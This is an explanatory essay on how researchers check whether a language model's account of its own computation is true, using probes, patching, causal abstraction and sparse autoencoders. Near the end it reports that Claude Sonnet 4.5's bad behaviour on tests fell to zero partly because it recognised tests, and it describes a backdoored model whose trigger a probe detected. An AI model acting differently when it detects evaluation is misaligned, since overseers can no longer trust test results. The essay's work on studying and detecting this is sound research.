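We can reward a model for true descriptions of its computation only if we have experiments that show which descriptions are true. Suppose we ask a model, "Contract A dates from 1998 and contract B from 2004. Which is later?" It answers "B" and explains, "I compared the two dates, then picked the later one."

Other methods would also lead to "B". The model might look only at contract B and choose it whenever its year is 2000 or later. A researcher can rule this out without looking inside the model, by dating contract A 1985 and contract B 1992. The shortcut would then give "A", even though contract B is later. A method that is right every time is harder to rule out. For example, each year might raise the score of its own contract, with later years raising it more. The later contract would then get the higher score without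 the model first working out which date was later. The explanation describes that step, so the researcher has to look for it in the activations.

### Is the information present?

Researchers often start with a probe, which is a simple classifier. They run the model on several thousand pairs of contracts, record its activations at the end of the question about each pair, and train the probe to predict from those activations which contract is later. If the probe is correct on 95 per cent of new pairs, the activations contain enough information to tell which contract is later in most cases.

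Some of that accuracy may come from the probe's own capacity to learn. In their survey of interpretability methods, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with accuracy on a control task that uses random labels. For example, the researcher could label each year red or blue at random and train a second probe to predict the colour of B's year. If the second probe is right 70 per cent of the time, the first is more accurate by 25 percentage points.

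Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe may compute a fact that the model never computed. With dates, even the simplest probe can do this. Suppose the activations contain the two years separately, each as a number along its own direction. The probe can then calculate:

year of B − year of A

Subtracting date A from date B gives a positive number whenever B is later. A linear probe can do this subtraction because it calculates weighted sums, so the probe itself could be comparing dates that the model had only stored.

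A successful probe therefore supports the claim that the model had the dates, but not that it compared them or used the comparison. To test for use, researchers can remove the information. If h stands for the activations and w for the direction the probe reads, they replace h with:

h − (h·w / w·w) w

This removes everything along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then gets more pairs wrong, it was probably using information stored in that direction. If its accuracy doesn't change, the model may still have used that information, because another copy may be stored elsewhere.

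### Does the answer depend on it?

Patching activations from one prompt into another is a more direct test. Let M be the model's score for "B" minus its score for "A", so that a positive M means it answers "B". The researcher needs two prompts that differ only in the year of contract B:

- With 1998 and 1985, M = −3 and the model answers "A".
- With 1998 and 2004, M = 5 and the model answers "B".

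The researcher runs the first prompt again, but at one layer copies in the activations for B's year from the second prompt. Suppose M rises to 3. The patching effect is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the copied activations reproduce:

effect = (M after patching − M for first prompt) / (M for second prompt − M for first prompt)

effect = (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

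An effect near 1 means these activations account for most of the difference, and an effect near 0 means they account for little of it. The formula is unreliable when the two prompts have almost the same M. If M were −0.1 for one prompt and 0.1 for the other, a change of 0.5 would count as an effect of 2.5.

Patching B's year in an early layer is much like editing the prompt. Patching becomes more informative when the researcher repeats it at other layers and positions. Suppose patching at B's year has a large effect at layer 5 and almost none at layer 20, while patching at the final token shows the reverse. The information about B's year must have moved to the final token between those layers. If patching contract A's year never has an effect, the model can't be comparing the dates.

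The choice of the second prompt matters too, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the second prompt had a word in place of B's year, the test would measure how the model tells a year from a word. Mueller and colleagues copy activations from real prompts instead of adding noise or setting activations to a constant, so that the model receives only values it would produce itself.

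A large effect supports the claim that the answer depended on the copied activations, but it doesn't show what they represent. They could represent the year 2004, the fact that the year starts with 20, or the result of the comparison.

### Do swaps inside the model match swaps in the procedure?

Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed procedure. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program that reads the years of contracts A and B, works out which is later, and names that contract. If the model works like this program, changing a step of the program should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the model.

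To test the comparison step, the researcher starts with the contracts from 1998 and 2004, where the program finds that B is later. A second prompt has contracts from 2003 and 2001, where the program finds that A is later. Replacing the first result with the second makes the program answer "A" on the first prompt. The researcher then makes the same swap in the model, copying only the activations that seem to hold the result of the comparison. If the model also answers "A", it matches the program on this swap.

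The years in this example rule out the possibility that the copied activations contained only one of the two years. With only the year of A, the model would have compared 2003 with 2004, and with only the year of B, it would have compared 1998 with 2001. Either way, it would still have answered "B". But activations that contained both years would have led to "A", so this swap can't prove that the model had already compared the years.

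Researchers repeat such swaps on many prompts and report how often the model gives the program's answer, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. If the model gave the program's answer in 184 of 200 swaps, the accuracy would be 92 per cent. The location of the swap also matters. Just before the output, the difference between the scores for "A" and "B" determines which contract the model chooses, so a perfect match there would not show how the model reached its choice. To support the explanation, the researcher has to find the result of the comparison earlier in the model's computation.

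The model is unlikely to store that result in dedicated neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns to rotate the activation vector so that a few of the new coordinates hold the result. Software then swaps those coordinates and rotates the vector back. Mueller and colleagues compared several methods for finding such variables, and this one performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, were no better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark used small models and short tasks, such as two-digit arithmetic and school science questions.

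Distributed alignment search learns which coordinates to swap from the answers the program should give. This is an advantage but also a risk, because the search may find a match that provides little evidence about how the model normally works.

### More than one procedure can fit

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model uses that procedure and no other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with networks small enough to search very thoroughly. The networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, for example:

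(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The researchers tried two candidate procedures on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. They also started from the network and looked for parts that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

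Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found in this way rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network learned several tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

These counts exaggerate the problem for self-explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons, but an explanation like "I compared the two dates" doesn't specify any neurons. Their finding that two different procedures passed the same test perfectly is more relevant. The networks were also tiny, and the researchers accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why.

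Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't establish which one is correct, since an explanation that needs an extra neuron could still be true. Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up on a single correct explanation and accepting any that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Such an explanation might be enough for someone who wants to know how a model will handle the next pair of contracts, but it would not show whether the model took the steps it described.

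### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a fairly simple way to translate between activations and the steps of a program. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions, for any procedure and any network that solves the task, some translation makes the two match.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer. A complicated enough translation can therefore identify the input from the activations, carry out the proposed procedure itself, and return activations that produce the right answer. The procedure then matches the network perfectly, even though the translation is carrying it out instead of the network.

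The researchers also showed this in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure first works out the order of the names. With a complex translation, this procedure matched language models with random weights 100 per cent of the time, although such models can't do the task. In a different task, one procedure matched only about half the time under every translation they tried, perhaps because even the most complex one was too simple. So the theorem doesn't mean that every search will succeed.

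When limited to rotations, the procedure came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A researcher testing the contract explanation should therefore start with a simple mapping, such as a rotation, and run the same search on a network with random weights. If both networks match the explanation, the result is not evidence about the trained model.

But a simple translation can miss a real mechanism, because models may store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues cite several examples, including the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found representing numbers. A model may therefore be making a comparison even if no rotation reveals it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

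### Features that change between training runs

The features that researchers use to describe a mechanism also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

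More encouragingly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has little effect. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the true features, different runs found the same small region of activation space but divided it up differently, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

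A researcher who finds a feature for "the second date is later" should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check whether the feature appears again. If it doesn't, the model may still represent the comparison, but the researcher would have to make the claim about a group of features.

### From one answer to a day's work

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, says that most interpretability techniques struggle with agents, long chains of thought and large models. The contract question is one line long and has a one-word answer, but an agent reviewing a company's files might read contract A and then contract B 50,000 tokens later.

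Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to analyze the attribution graph of even a short prompt. If each token took roughly two hours, analyzing 100,000 tokens of an agent's output would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. AI agents could do much of this analysis, but Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat the same error in every explanation it produces. Training the cross-layer transcoders used to make these graphs can also take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion weights.

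Longer tasks also make interventions harder to interpret. If a researcher changes an activation early in the task, the agent may write a different sentence, open a different file and get different results from its tools. After a few steps, the altered run and the original may have too little in common for comparing their activations to be very informative.

Finding the step that matters and testing only that step is more practical. Suppose the agent wrote "B is later" in its notes and copied this into its report an hour afterwards. The researcher can change the note to see whether the report changes too, then use patching on the moment the agent wrote the note. This works only if the agent left a note or the researcher can find the comparison some other way.

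### Showing that nothing else mattered

Tests may show that the model did compare the dates before choosing. The explanation also suggests that nothing else decided the answer, which is much harder to confirm. Researchers can remove the parts of the model that seem to make the comparison and, in a separate test, keep only those parts. In both cases, they remove a part by replacing its activations with reference values, such as those from an unrelated prompt.

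Suppose M is 5 in the whole model, 2 without the comparison parts, and 4 with only those parts. Two of the measures that Barez and colleagues define are then:

necessity = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

sufficiency = 4/5 = 0.8

The comparison parts can produce the answer largely by themselves, but without them M is still positive, so the model still answers "B". Something else may also favour "B", such as a tendency to choose the contract mentioned second. The explanation "I compared the two dates" would be true, but the model might have answered "B" without comparing them.

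Alternatively, the remaining 2 points may have appeared only because of the intervention. When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, which is known as self-repair. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

A search can also miss backup mechanisms. If either of two components can do a job, removing them one at a time has no effect, so both look irrelevant. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three. One well-designed swap can provide good evidence that a step took place, but testing for every other influence would take an impractical number of swaps.

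According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits that researchers find (sets of connected components that perform a task) typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a model's behaviour. Circuits can also leave out components that work against the right answer, so Mueller and colleagues score circuits in two ways. One score measures how well a method finds components that help the model do the task. The other measures how closely the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, including its tendency to make mistakes. The second is more useful for checking an explanation, because an influence that nearly led the model to a different answer is part of how it chose.

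Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of a model they searched. They would accept the claim that there was no circuit for deception among the components with the top 10 per cent of importance scores, but not that the model has no such circuit. They describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to bad behaviour and misses one with a harmless label. A probe's failure to find information is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form the probe can't detect.

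Careful explanations of very simple networks have also turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, such as finding the combined effect of two rearrangements. One team proposed a detailed explanation in 2023, and a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered them.

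### Checking a model's report

Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for any claim about a model's mechanism. Importance scores should agree with the measured effects of interventions. The mechanism should account for most of the behaviour. The finding should hold under changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt. The mechanism's components should be necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. The explanation should help people understand or predict the model.

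Specificity is easy to overlook. If removing the parts thought to make the comparison also stops the model from answering "B" to questions about colours, those parts may only help it write "B", whatever the question.

Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds for these criteria may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five takes a lot of resources. They also propose four checks for self-explanations. The table applies them to the contract example and adds a weakness of each.

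| Check | Test in the contract example | How a false explanation could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the result of the comparison inside the model and see whether the answer changes. | A different procedure may respond to the change in the same way. |
| Agreement with other methods | See whether probes, features and circuits all point to a comparison. | The methods may share a wrong assumption, for example that models store information linearly. |
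| Rewording and resampling | Ask how the model chose in several ways, several times. | The model may repeat the same textbook explanation every time. |
| Calibration | Compare the model's stated confidence in its explanations with how often they pass the other checks. | Good calibration on average doesn't make a particular explanation true. |

Evidence from interventions should count the most. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had said it carried the 1 every time Anthropic asked how it did the sum, that would have shown only that it consistently explained sums that way. Inconsistent explanations are more informative, since they can't all be right.

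Barez and colleagues consider self-reports fairly weak evidence that needs independent confirmation. They recommend using the reports to suggest hypotheses and choose cases to investigate. A report like "I compared the two dates" is useful because researchers can test whether the model used that procedure. A report that the model has no hidden goal is much less useful, because it describes no step that researchers could look for.

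### Complete understanding or useful tasks

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers should keep trying to fully understand how neural networks work. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can confuse and mislead a programmer, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also thinks methods based on real understanding are more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

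Gao says this is still far away. Every existing technique scores exactly zero by the strongest standards proposed, so researchers have to use weaker ones. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Juana. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with circuits of about six channels and neurons, which a person can often understand in a day. But they did so by training new models with very few connections, so the result doesn't show how existing models work. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the technique to them.

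In a comment on Gao's post, one commenter doubts that the goal is attainable even for a single question about a model, because being certain of the answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and components that work against the answer.

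Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to try to reverse-engineer models completely, but now chooses problems that have a measurable result and matter for the safety of advanced AI. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and developing complex ones only if the simple ones fail. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and believes it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks than by improving how well they reconstructed activations. It still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

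In its main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. But the intervention could have had side effects, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling these out is a central difficulty in such work.

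Probes can also be useful for detecting a behaviour without explaining it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to behave badly whenever a certain trigger appeared. A simple probe separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, even though the researchers had built it from unrelated examples, such as a "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous.

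Examining a model's internals doesn't always help, though. Barez and colleagues cite research in which tools such as activation oracles gave AI agents investigating another model no clear advantage over testing its behaviour. They also note that prompting often controls models better than changing their activations does.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects that a focus on foreseeable benefits discourages fundamental discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The disagreement is partly about how to divide effort. Google DeepMind doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and Gao's own programme relies on metrics that measure partial progress.

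Probes and swaps can already provide evidence that a model compared the contracts' dates, which may be enough to predict its next answer. Only a near-complete understanding of the model could show that nothing else influenced its choice. Researchers may reach that understanding first in a small model they have trained to be easy to interpret, but a large commercial model could still compare dates differently.
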